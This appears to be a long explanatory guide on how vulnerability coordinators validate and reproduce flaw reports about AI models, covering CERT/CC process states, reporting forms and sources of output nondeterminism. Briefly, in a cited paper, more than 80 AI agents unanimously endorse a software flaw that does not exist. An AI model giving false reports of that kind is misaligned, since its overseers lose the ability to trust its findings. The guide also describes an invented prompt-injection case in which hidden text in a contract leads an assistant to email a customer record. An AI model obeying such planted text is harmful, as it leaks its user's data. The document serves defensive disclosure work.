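# How Vulnerability Coordinators Can Reproduce and Validate Flaws in AI Models

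## What a coordinator does with a flaw report, and why AI models make it harder

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw in a product privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. A vulnerability coordinator is a neutral third party that handles the report between the person who found the flaw and the companies whose products have it. One of the best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this work since 1988. Many countries also have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that coordinates disclosure.

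Researchers and companies developed this practice for ordinary software, but they now also find flaws in how AI models behave. For example, a prompt might get a chatbot to give weapon-making instructions that its provider forbids, or hidden text on a web page might lead an AI assistant to send its user's files to a stranger. A coordinator who receives such a report has to decide whether it is true. This is difficult when the model's output varies from run to run, and when the provider (the company that trains or serves the model, called the vendor in disclosure practice) keeps the model on its own machines and can change it without notice.

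A model flaw here means model behaviour that violates a stated or implied safety or security policy. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability almost as broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A coding error in the software around a model, such as a login page that leaks passwords, is an ordinary bug that existing practice already handles.

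### The path of an ordinary bug

Suppose a researcher finds that a home router lets in anyone who types a password longer than 256 characters. She sends the manufacturer the product name, the firmware version and the steps to reproduce the flaw. An analyst there checks that the company made the router and still supports it, then follows the steps on a test unit and gets in. Engineers find the faulty line of code and write a patch. Meanwhile, both sides observe an embargo, which CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models* describes as an informal agreement to publish nothing until some later point. The manufacturer then releases the patch, both sides publish an advisory, and router owners install the new firmware.

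Nobody in this story needed a coordinator, but the researcher would have wanted one if the manufacturer had ignored her letters or disputed the finding, or if a dozen brands had shipped the same faulty code. CERT/CC gives much the same reasons for involving a coordinator, and adds cases where the reporter is inexperienced or the flaw risks major damage to infrastructure. Once CERT/CC accepts a case, it contacts the vendor, works with the vendor on a patch if one is needed, and may publish its own note at the end, according to its *Request Guidelines*. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice in detail, and CERT/CC now revises it as a website.

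A coordinator is neutral mostly because it neither found the flaw nor sells the product. This is useful because, under CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, a report may count as credible once "an analyst who is neither the reporter nor the vendor" has confirmed the flaw independently. A neutral coordinator still makes decisions, and CERT/CC tells reporters that it will consider their comments but keeps the final say.

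An organisation does not hold the role of coordinator permanently. CERT/CC has at various times been finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator, though not usually all at the same time. Its list of organisations that can help with a difficult case includes the Japanese, Finnish and Dutch national bodies, as well as Google and Microsoft. Google can be a third party in a dispute about another company's router, but not when the flaw is in its own language model. This is a reason to send AI cases to a body that doesn't sell models.

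### Validation, and whether it requires reproduction

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a formal protocol for disclosure cases with many parties. CERT/CC still describes Vultron as a research project, but its vocabulary for the stages of a case is the most exact available. CERT/CC's *Report Management Process Model* defines six working states for a report, plus a placeholder for reports that have not yet arrived. Each party keeps its own state for the same report, so a coordinator can mark it Valid before the vendor has looked at it.

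| State | What it means | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The report has arrived and the recipient has yet to judge it | Valid, Invalid |
| Invalid | The report fails the recipient's criteria for now | Valid, Closed |
| Valid | The report meets the criteria and awaits a priority | Accepted, Deferred |
| Accepted | The recipient is working on it; a coordinator looks for vendors and notifies them | Deferred, Closed |
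| Deferred | The recipient considers the report valid but is not working on it | Accepted, Closed |
| Closed | No work remains | None |

A report leaves the Received state through validation. The protocol recommends that recipients validate every report in some way, and makes a more technical check optional. Each recipient sets its own criteria, so a coordinator can mark a report Invalid because it falls outside the coordinator's remit, even if the coordinator believes the report is accurate. A report can also stay in Invalid to give the reporter a chance to supply missing information. This matters for AI models because a coordinator who can't reproduce the behaviour at first can keep the report open without deciding whether it is true.

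Reproducing a flaw means obtaining the reported behaviour again, independently of the reporter. It is one kind of evidence for validation, which means deciding that a report describes a real flaw that merits action. With the router, reproduction nearly settles the matter, since an analyst who gets in with a 300-character password has little left to decide. But a vendor may also confirm a flaw by finding the mistake in its own source code, before anyone outside has repeated the attack. And an analyst may repeat a behaviour perfectly and still find that it breaks no policy. For example, almost anyone can get a chatbot to state a falsehood, but somebody still has to decide whether that falsehood is a flaw.

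CERT/CC does not expect a coordinator to reproduce every report. Its guidance describes replicating a report's main claims as an important step and warns that each recipient of a case may need to validate the report independently. But confirmation by the vendor is also enough to make a report credible, and Vultron recommends that a vendor who has confirmed a flaw in its own product mark the report Valid, whatever the quality of the original write-up. If nobody has confirmed anything, the analyst weighs signs that the report is credible against signs that it is not. *Interactions Between the Vultron Protocol and SSVC*, which links the protocol to CERT/CC's scheme for setting priorities, states that this judgement is often the only validation available to a coordinator that lacks the resources, time or skill to reproduce the flaw.

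The American cyber defence agency CISA handles reports similarly. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory runs disclosure cases for the agency. Analysts put the researcher in touch with the vendor and ask the vendor to validate the claim. A verification and validation laboratory assesses technical impact if necessary, and steps in when a vendor or researcher stops cooperating. The coordinator therefore does its own testing mainly when it can't get confirmation from the usual source.

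A coordinator with an AI report will often have to fall back on judging its credibility. CERT/CC tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to disqualify it, because doing extra work on a bad report is better than turning away a good one. A report is more credible if it is specific about what is affected, describes an attack, and contains enough detail or working code for someone else to repeat it. It is less credible if it is vague about versions, consists of pictures with no written account, or depends on conditions that almost never occur. CERT/CC also holds that these signs have no common scale, so an analyst cannot add them up into a score.

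Several of these signs would count against an honest report about a model, so a coordinator that applied them mechanically would reject reports it should keep. The reporter may not know the model's version, because the provider never displayed it, and may have kept only a screenshot of the conversation. Behaviour that appears once in fifty attempts looks much like a flaw with extremely rare preconditions, although an attacker with a script can make fifty attempts in a minute. CERT/CC says that its criteria are not ironclad rules and that other coordinators may prefer different guidance, which leaves room to interpret the signs differently for models.

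### Text drawn at random, on somebody else's computer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An early token can determine the rest of the answer. Suppose that after a forbidden request, the probability is 0.97 for a word that begins a refusal and 0.03 for a word that begins a compliant answer, and that the rest of the answer always follows suit. The forbidden answer then appears in about 3% of runs. A coordinator who tries the prompt ten times has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of seeing only refusals, even though the report is accurate.

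Most users reach a leading model only through its provider's website or its API, which lets other programs send it requests. The provider keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that define the model, on its own computers. It sets or limits the sampling options, chooses which version of the model handles each request, and commonly puts its own instructions before the user's text. It may also run filters that block requests or answers. An outsider sees only the text sent and the text returned, and often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

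One of the four difficulties this creates for a coordinator is **varying output**. A failed attempt to reproduce the flaw on the router is decent evidence against the report, but a failed attempt on a model may be due to chance. The useful measure is the success rate, the share of runs under stated conditions in which the reported behaviour appears. A single screenshot shows only that this rate is above zero.

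Providers can also make **unannounced changes**. A router keeps its old firmware until somebody updates it, so an analyst can buy one second-hand and test the version in the report. An AI provider, however, can replace the model behind its service overnight. In the web edition of the CERT guide, CERT/CC lists this speed as an advantage of software that runs as an online service, because the company can often get a fix to most customers quickly. But the coordinator may find that the behaviour has gone before anyone tested it, with no old copy to test and no way of knowing whether the provider fixed the flaw, changed something unrelated, or changed nothing.

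**Lack of access** makes both problems worse. CERT/CC advises vendors to give their analysts virtual machines, a test network and debuggers (programs for watching other software as it runs). An analyst inside an AI company can have the equivalents, including the weights and the records of past requests. An outside coordinator typically has an ordinary customer account, which the provider can suspend for sending the kind of prompt that the report describes.

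Finally, the coordinator may have **no one to contact**. CERT/CC, which discusses AI cases in its guide and in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (August 2024), gives the example of vulnerability note VU#425163. The note concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in many small corrections, are open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the program mislabels them. CERT/CC could find no obvious recipient for the report, because the researchers who devised the method had not deployed it in a product and no one could list the developers who had. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) discusses the same note and adds that machine-learning researchers would have been puzzled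 to see an official identifier for something they had known about for years.

The vendor of a hosted chatbot is easier to identify, since the provider's name is on the page. The more likely problem is that nobody at the company treats the behaviour as something to receive reports about. CERT/CC often finds vendors unprepared for outside reports, either because they are small or new, or because they have deep experience in another field but little in internet security. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classes 44% of AI vendors as silent on AI flaws and another 39% as restrictive, meaning that they dismiss AI reports or have no channel for them. Acceptance was 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs, 27% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and 17% for hallucinations (confident falsehoods). These totals include many firms that only build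 applications or sell data services. Model providers made up most of the remaining 16%, which state what is in and out of scope, so a coordinator with a flaw in a major model probably has better prospects than the totals suggest.

### Adapt the process or replace it

The Software Engineering Institute responded by setting up a specialised team alongside CERT/CC, the Artificial Intelligence Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which it announced on 28 November 2023. The team analyses and responds to threats and security incidents that arise from AI and machine learning, and leads research on responding to incidents and mitigating vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* dates the idea to the summer of 2023 and describes a talk on the team's early experience that Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill gave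 at the 2024 RSA security conference. McIlvenny later advised the group behind FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

The institute is thus assuming that established practice can be extended to cover AI, as many others do. *Building Trust* (2024) keeps almost all of the usual process: the reporter goes to the model provider first, and the provider has the main responsibility for sorting reports under a public policy. It argues for this because many of the problems of AI disclosure have parallels in ordinary disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) would add coordination centres that route reports by tag, because one failure may carry over to several models and systems. A company could subscribe to reports about its own model, and a government agency to reports that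 bear on cybersecurity.

Others on this side want larger changes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, contrasts the well-established process for software with the ad hoc handling of harm reports about AI, and proposes a separate process for algorithmic flaws, including those that are not security matters. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls for more working demonstrations of attacks on machine learning, because published attacks tend to skip practical obstacles such as how the attacker would gain access. Such demonstrations depend on reproducing the attack, which is harder when it works only three times in a hundred.

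The position paper *Mind the Gap*, first posted in December 2024, disagrees, arguing that adapting the existing processes will fail. After the classifier case, CERT/CC's guide concedes that the traditional model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit at least some problems in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026) credits disclosure by outsiders with better security and faster patches in ordinary software, but it also finds that the existing processes lack precedents for many cases specific to machine learning.

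For a coordinator, the dispute is only about whether a report can contain enough evidence to validate a flaw. Vultron's states do not require a program to behave the same way twice, because the protocol lets each recipient set the criteria for validation. A report about a chatbot can move from Received to Invalid for lack of detail, and then to Valid, just as a report about a router can. With conventional software, coordinators could assume that a version number and a list of steps would let a stranger see what the reporter saw, but that assumption does not carry over to models. If reports about models can include enough for a stranger to test, the adapters have a good case, at least where there is a provider to notify. If they cannot, a coordinator must rely on the provider's word and a judgement of credibility, and the sceptics are right about validation, the part of the process that matters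 most here.

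## Turning a report into a claim that can be tested

Suppose a reporter tells a coordinator that an AI assistant "steals data from documents". An analyst who opens a few documents with the assistant and sees nothing wrong has learned almost nothing, because the reporter didn't say which documents she used, how often it happened, or what counts as stealing. The coordinator has to turn her message into a claim about what the model did under stated conditions, so that someone else can recreate those conditions and see whether it happens again.

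In this invented case, the coordinator asks the reporter how she ran her test. The assistant can read its user's files and send email. She gave it two files: a contract containing a line of white text on a white background, and a dummy customer record with a made-up name and reference number. The hidden line told the assistant to email any customer records to an outside address, which was her own second mailbox. She then asked for a summary of the contract. She ran the test 20 times, and in 6 runs the assistant sent the dummy record to the outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in material the model reads acts as an instruction.

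The coordinator can now write the claim down.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's general name for the model; exact version unknown |
| Access route | The provider's API, from a paid account in Germany |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; the reporter's own two-line system prompt; tools for reading files and sending email |
| Input | The contract with the hidden line, the dummy record, and a request to summarise the contract |
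| Criterion for success | The outside mailbox receives a message containing the record's reference number |
| Success rate | 6 of 20 runs, each in a new session |
| Date | 14 September 2026, 14:00 to 15:10 UTC |

Unlike the original message, this claim could turn out to be false. If an analyst recreates the conditions and the record never leaves in 200 runs, either something has changed or the reporter made a mistake. The claim is also much narrower, since it covers only one contract and one wording of the hidden line. The 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, which a statistician would express as a confidence interval.

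The planted record makes success easy to recognise. A search of the mailbox for the reference number can serve as the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as the reported behaviour. If the reporter had counted any "attempt to leak data", two analysts could disagree about a run in which the assistant drafted the email but didn't send it. Using a dummy record also keeps real customers out of the test. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws similarly requires any account used as a victim to be a test account that the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

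Most flaws have no reference number to search for. To test a report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, someone first has to write down what makes an answer dangerous. A reporter who counts every answer that mentions a drug dose and a coordinator who counts only wrong doses could get failure rates of 60% and 10% from the same outputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on such apples-to-oranges comparisons or on low-validity measurements.

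*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a large trial of flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The 495 participants prepared 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for a panel drawn largely from the institute and its partners. The software did not let participants label each output, for example as safe or unsafe. The organisers later called such labels the most powerful single addition they could make, and found that automatic scoring without human labels confused people more than it helped.

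### The evidence to ask for

The most useful item is the full transcript as text, including earlier turns, attached files and every tool call the model made. A screenshot from the example would show an ordinary contract and summary, but not the hidden line or the email sent in the background. An analyst who retyped the conversation from it would therefore be testing a harmless document.

The coordinator also needs the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. If the reporter's own system prompt told the assistant to obey any instruction it found in a file, the assistant did what she told it to do and there may be no flaw. The provider may have added instructions that neither she nor the coordinator can read, and the coordinator should record those as "unknown". The list of tools is just as important. Without a tool for sending email, the assistant can't leak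 the record that way, so the coordinator would see no successes however many times it ran the test.

How these parts connect can also change the result. At DEF CON, OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful prompts and answers. While judging reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that when WildGuard flagged a prompt or answer, their set-up asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see it. A coordinator who tested OLMo with a stricter set-up would have tested a different system from the one in the reports.

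Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. At a temperature near zero, the record in the example might leak in nearly every run or in almost none, and either result would seem to contradict the reporter's 6 leaks in 20 runs. Chat websites often hide these settings, so if a flaw was found on one, the coordinator may only be able to test it there.

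A session identifier is a label the provider's system gives to one conversation. The coordinator usually can't look anything up with it, but the provider's staff can use it to find their log of the conversation, which may show which model version answered and which filters ran. Without it, they have to search by account and time, or try to reproduce the flaw. The time of the test, with its time zone, is also the best clue to the version when the reporter used an alias, a general name that the provider can switch to a different version at any time.

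Region is easy to forget, but it can matter because a provider may offer different features or follow different laws in different countries. *FLARE-AI* notes that developers who advised on its reporting form wanted it to include the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

The reporter should count every attempt, including the failures. Six successes in 20 runs and six in 2,000 would look identical if she attached only the six successful transcripts. At DEF CON, the organisers' software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not mislead the panel by submitting only the runs that showed the flaw. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match the logged data.

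It also helps to know how many other inputs the reporter tried. Suppose she had tested forty wordings of the hidden line, 20 times each, and sent in the most successful one. Luck would probably account for part of its 6-in-20 success rate, so new runs would tend to give a lower rate. This would not make her report dishonest, and the coordinator can correct for it by estimating the rate from the new runs alone.

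Someone also has to name the policy the behaviour breaks. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show a violation of a system's intended design unless the provider has stated that intent, so the DEF CON trial used new documentation stating OLMo's purpose. Cattell and colleagues had proposed judging flaws against such documents, with a way to widen the scope to common uses the provider had not foreseen. The documentation did not settle every case at DEF CON, because whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it.

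The policy in the example can be implicit, since few people would want a stranger's contract to be able to make their assistant email customer records. Other cases are more debatable. Transluce, an independent evaluator, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for the flaws it finds in AI systems. It calls a flaw a "security vulnerability" only if the flaw is reproducible, clearly defined, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to help malicious actors soon, and feasible to fix by technical means. It classes most other problems with model behaviour and safeguards as behavioural flaws. If a coordinator's claim doesn't state which policy the behaviour violates, the coordinator may reproduce the behaviour and then find that the provider disputes whether it matters.

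### What reporting forms collect

Reporters usually answer the questions on a form, and few questions on existing forms cover this evidence. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for the study behind FLARE-AI, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The table below includes ranges because some questions appear only after certain answers.

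| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, disclosure form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities | 6 | 13–19 |
| OpenAI, form for reporting content | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 |
| OECD, a reporting framework with no public form yet | 7 | 29 |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | 8–9 | 10–12 |
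| AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents | 9 | 10 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | 9 | 10 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 |
| CISA, incident form | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

A form with more fields takes the reporter more work, but it doesn't necessarily collect enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. According to *FLARE-AI*, most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave further details to open text boxes. A name such as Claude covers several model families and versions, different modes, and access through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers said they need to know the model, version, access channel and location to fix a flaw.

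CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the full product name, the version tested (or "unknown"), a technical description with a proof of concept if possible, the conditions necessary for an attack, and the tools the reporter used. These questions suit a router better than a model, and none covers sampling settings, session identifiers or the number of attempts. Reporters can add these details, since the main boxes hold 20,000 characters each and the form accepts a file of up to 10 megabytes, but those who don't know that the details matter will probably leave them out.

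FLARE-AI is an attempt to collect more information without making the form longer for everyone. Its required fields are the affected system, a classification of the flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, a timestamp, and an identifier for the reporter, who can stay anonymous. The system's name and version, the timestamp and the description help with reproduction. Most of the other information a coordinator would want is optional, including the steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers, statistical metrics, location, evidence files and the policy concerned. A reporter can therefore complete the form correctly without giving the coordinator anything to run.

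The sample report in the paper is inconsistent about which model is affected. Its system and version fields list GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it describes an attack that copied the final layer of weights from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The hidden dimensions it reports (1,024 and 2,048) also belong to those two models. A coordinator who trusted the version field would test the wrong model. Automatic routing would not reveal the mistake, because all three models belong to OpenAI and the report would still reach the right company.

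The sample also gives little detail about test conditions. Its steps name the API options that the attack needs, outline the mathematics, and refer to code in supplementary materials, but they do not record when the attack worked or how many attempts it took. The only indication of frequency is the label "uncommon". The mismatch between the version field and the transcript may be a slip, since the report was written to illustrate a file format. But if specialists can produce such a mismatch in an example report, coordinators should expect the same from the public and check that the two agree before running anything.

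The form matters especially to CERT/CC because it connects to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases. FLARE-AI can convert its reports into CERT/CC's format. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and its sister team AISIRT review reports from FLARE-AI and, if a report warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number for a vulnerability.

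Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that their system was a demonstration when it was released in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. After 17 November 2026, reports meant for CISA must go through a separate platform, VINCE-NT, but reporters can still reach CERT/CC through the older portal.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI improves triage, the sorting of reports by credibility and urgency, or helps coordinators reach correct decisions more often. During the consultations, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. This is evidence about how easy the form is to use, but the paper leaves the form's effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work.

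### How much to ask of a reporter

Several of the same people had argued for richer reports a year earlier, in 2025. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard flaw report that would be quick to fill out and would also help developers validate, triage and reproduce the flaw. Longpre and Appel summarise its contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags for setting priorities. Some fields are filled in automatically on submission, and others are optional.

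For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend attaching statistics on how often undesirable outputs appear for relevant prompts. The recipient can use this rate to tell a rare accident from a dependable attack and compare it with the result of its own test. The reporter in the example only partly met this recommendation, because her rate of 6 in 20 comes from repeated runs of one document. To show how widely the assistant obeys hidden instructions, she would need to test a range of documents and wordings, and the resulting rate could differ greatly from 6 in 20.

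The DEF CON trial partly supports asking for this broader evidence. Most submissions failed at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had demonstrated a known kind of failure once without showing that it was systematic. The organisers began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures, then had to stop paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. Both the original refusals and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but after several discussions with the panel he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350.

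His success also shows how much effort such evidence takes. The organisers were in the room and ran what they called a submitter help desk, and they doubt that the event would have succeeded without it. A coordinator that receives reports through a web form can't offer as much help. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI warned that too many required fields would reduce submissions, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A reporter who finds the form too much trouble may post the flaw on social media instead, or tell nobody.

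It now takes little effort to write a plausible report with no evidence behind it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed its bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it could not keep up with the volume of submissions. In the paper's own work on automated bug-finding, more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to look for errors, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that did not exist. A single practical test exposed the error. These cases concern ordinary software, but coordinators for AI flaws have the same reason to want proof that somebody tested the reported flaw.

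The coordinator can collect information in stages. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes a "Pending" state in which coordinators can ask the reporter questions before accepting a case. The coordinator could therefore use a short form to ask first for details that nobody can recover later: the exact input, the time, the access route, the session identifier and the number of attempts. The coordinator can look up the policy itself, and measure the success rate with its own runs if the reporter never did. This order helps honest but inexperienced reporters, who may have seen something real without knowing how to document it.

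Coordinators should not require a minimum reproduction rate before taking a report seriously. OpenAI (2026) requires prompt injections that hijack an agent or leak data to be reproducible at least 50% of the time to qualify for its safety bounty. The invented flaw, at 30%, would not qualify. Yet if that rate is accurate and the runs are independent, an attacker who sends the contract to ten users has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of causing at least one of them to lose a record. A company can reasonably limit what it pays for, but a coordinator can still mark the report Valid when the rate is too low for a bounty.

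## Why the same prompt gives different results

In the invented case, the assistant leaked the customer record in 6 of 20 runs, although the reporter used the same contract and the same request every time. A coordinator who repeats her test might count 3 leaks, 9, or none. An unannounced model update could explain the difference, but so could several conditions that vary while the model stays the same. A coordinator who knows these conditions can match more of them to the reporter's and is less likely to dismiss an honest report.

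### Temperature and random sampling

Behind each next-token probability is a raw score called a logit. The temperature, T, affects how software turns these scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum covers all tokens:

P(i, T) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token becomes likelier still. A high temperature narrows them. Suppose that after a forbidden request, a model can begin its answer with only three tokens:

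| First token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 100% | 72.3% | 60% | 53.8% |
| "I" (as in "I can't help") | 0% | 27.5% | 37% | 38.9% |
| "Sure" | 0% | 0.2% | 3% | 7.3% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the most likely token each time, a method called greedy decoding. If "Sure" always leads to the forbidden answer, the flaw appears about once in 14 runs at a temperature of 1.5, once in 33 at 1, once in 550 at 0.5, and never at 0.

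Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. At a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. At temperature 1, "Sorry" and "I" already make up 97%, so the software removes "Sure" and the flaw no longer appears. If a report gives the temperature but not top-p, a coordinator could end up looking for an answer that the software can't produce.

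A model may not refuse the same harmful request every time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start a random number generator) at each of four temperatures. A separate model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed from one seed to another for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, it still changed for 5% to 12%.

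Some of that variation came from the judge. For one model at temperature zero, Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes to the judge alone. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1 (3.0%), possibly because the more random answers were less coherent and failed to address the request. A coordinator therefore can't assume that raising the temperature will expose a flaw.

In Larsen's tests, requests near the edge of the rules were the least stable. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% got the same label in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. If larger models behave similarly, the hardest flaws to reproduce will often be those that are already debatable as flaws. But Larsen tested small models with plain requests, and the results may not carry over to leading commercial models or to jailbreaks.

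Even a coordinator who knows the reporter's temperature may be unable to set it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the API returns an error if a customer using Claude Opus 5 changes temperature, top-p or top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) from the default. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer quotes an error message saying that GPT-5-nano supports only a temperature of 1.

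A temperature setting can have no effect without causing an error, so a reporter can write "temperature 0" in good faith about runs that used another value. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call. Calls to OpenAI's reasoning models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned no error, but the models ran at their default temperature. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature for its reasoning model also has no effect and causes no error.

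On some newer models, customers can instead control how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. Anthropic calls this thinking and offers five effort levels on Opus 5, from low to max, with high as the default. Thinking is on by default in Opus 5 and off by default in Opus 4.8. Each intermediate token is another random draw that can affect the answer, so the claim should include the effort level as well as the temperature.

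A few providers let customers fix the seed. Cohere says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that model updates may invalidate the seed. The seed helps a coordinator only if the reporter set it and wrote it down.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt can give different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

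Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A model computes its score for each possible next token from a very large number of such sums, so changing the order shifts the scores slightly. This usually doesn't matter, because the top token scores well above the others. But if two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then builds on a different token.

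*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a model's two most likely words swapping rank between two runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the software chose "have".

Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel calculations on GPUs, the processors that run most large models. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gets identical results every time. The lab instead attributes the changes to variation in the batch, the group of customers' requests that the server processes together. With a small batch, the software may split one long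 sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of the additions. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can change the answer even though no text leaks between customers.

The lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let the model write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The lab next replaced the software routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

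This result is strong evidence for the batching explanation, because the variation disappeared when the lab removed the suspected cause. Whoever runs the server can therefore eliminate this variation, but responses will be slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the lab's improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has built on the same method. An outside coordinator can use these tools on an open model, but only the provider can use them on a closed one.

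Hardware and number format, which determines how much the computer rounds, also affect the results. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs (two or four), and the batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The competition had only 30 problems, so a few changed answers had a large effect on the score. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was 1.04 points.

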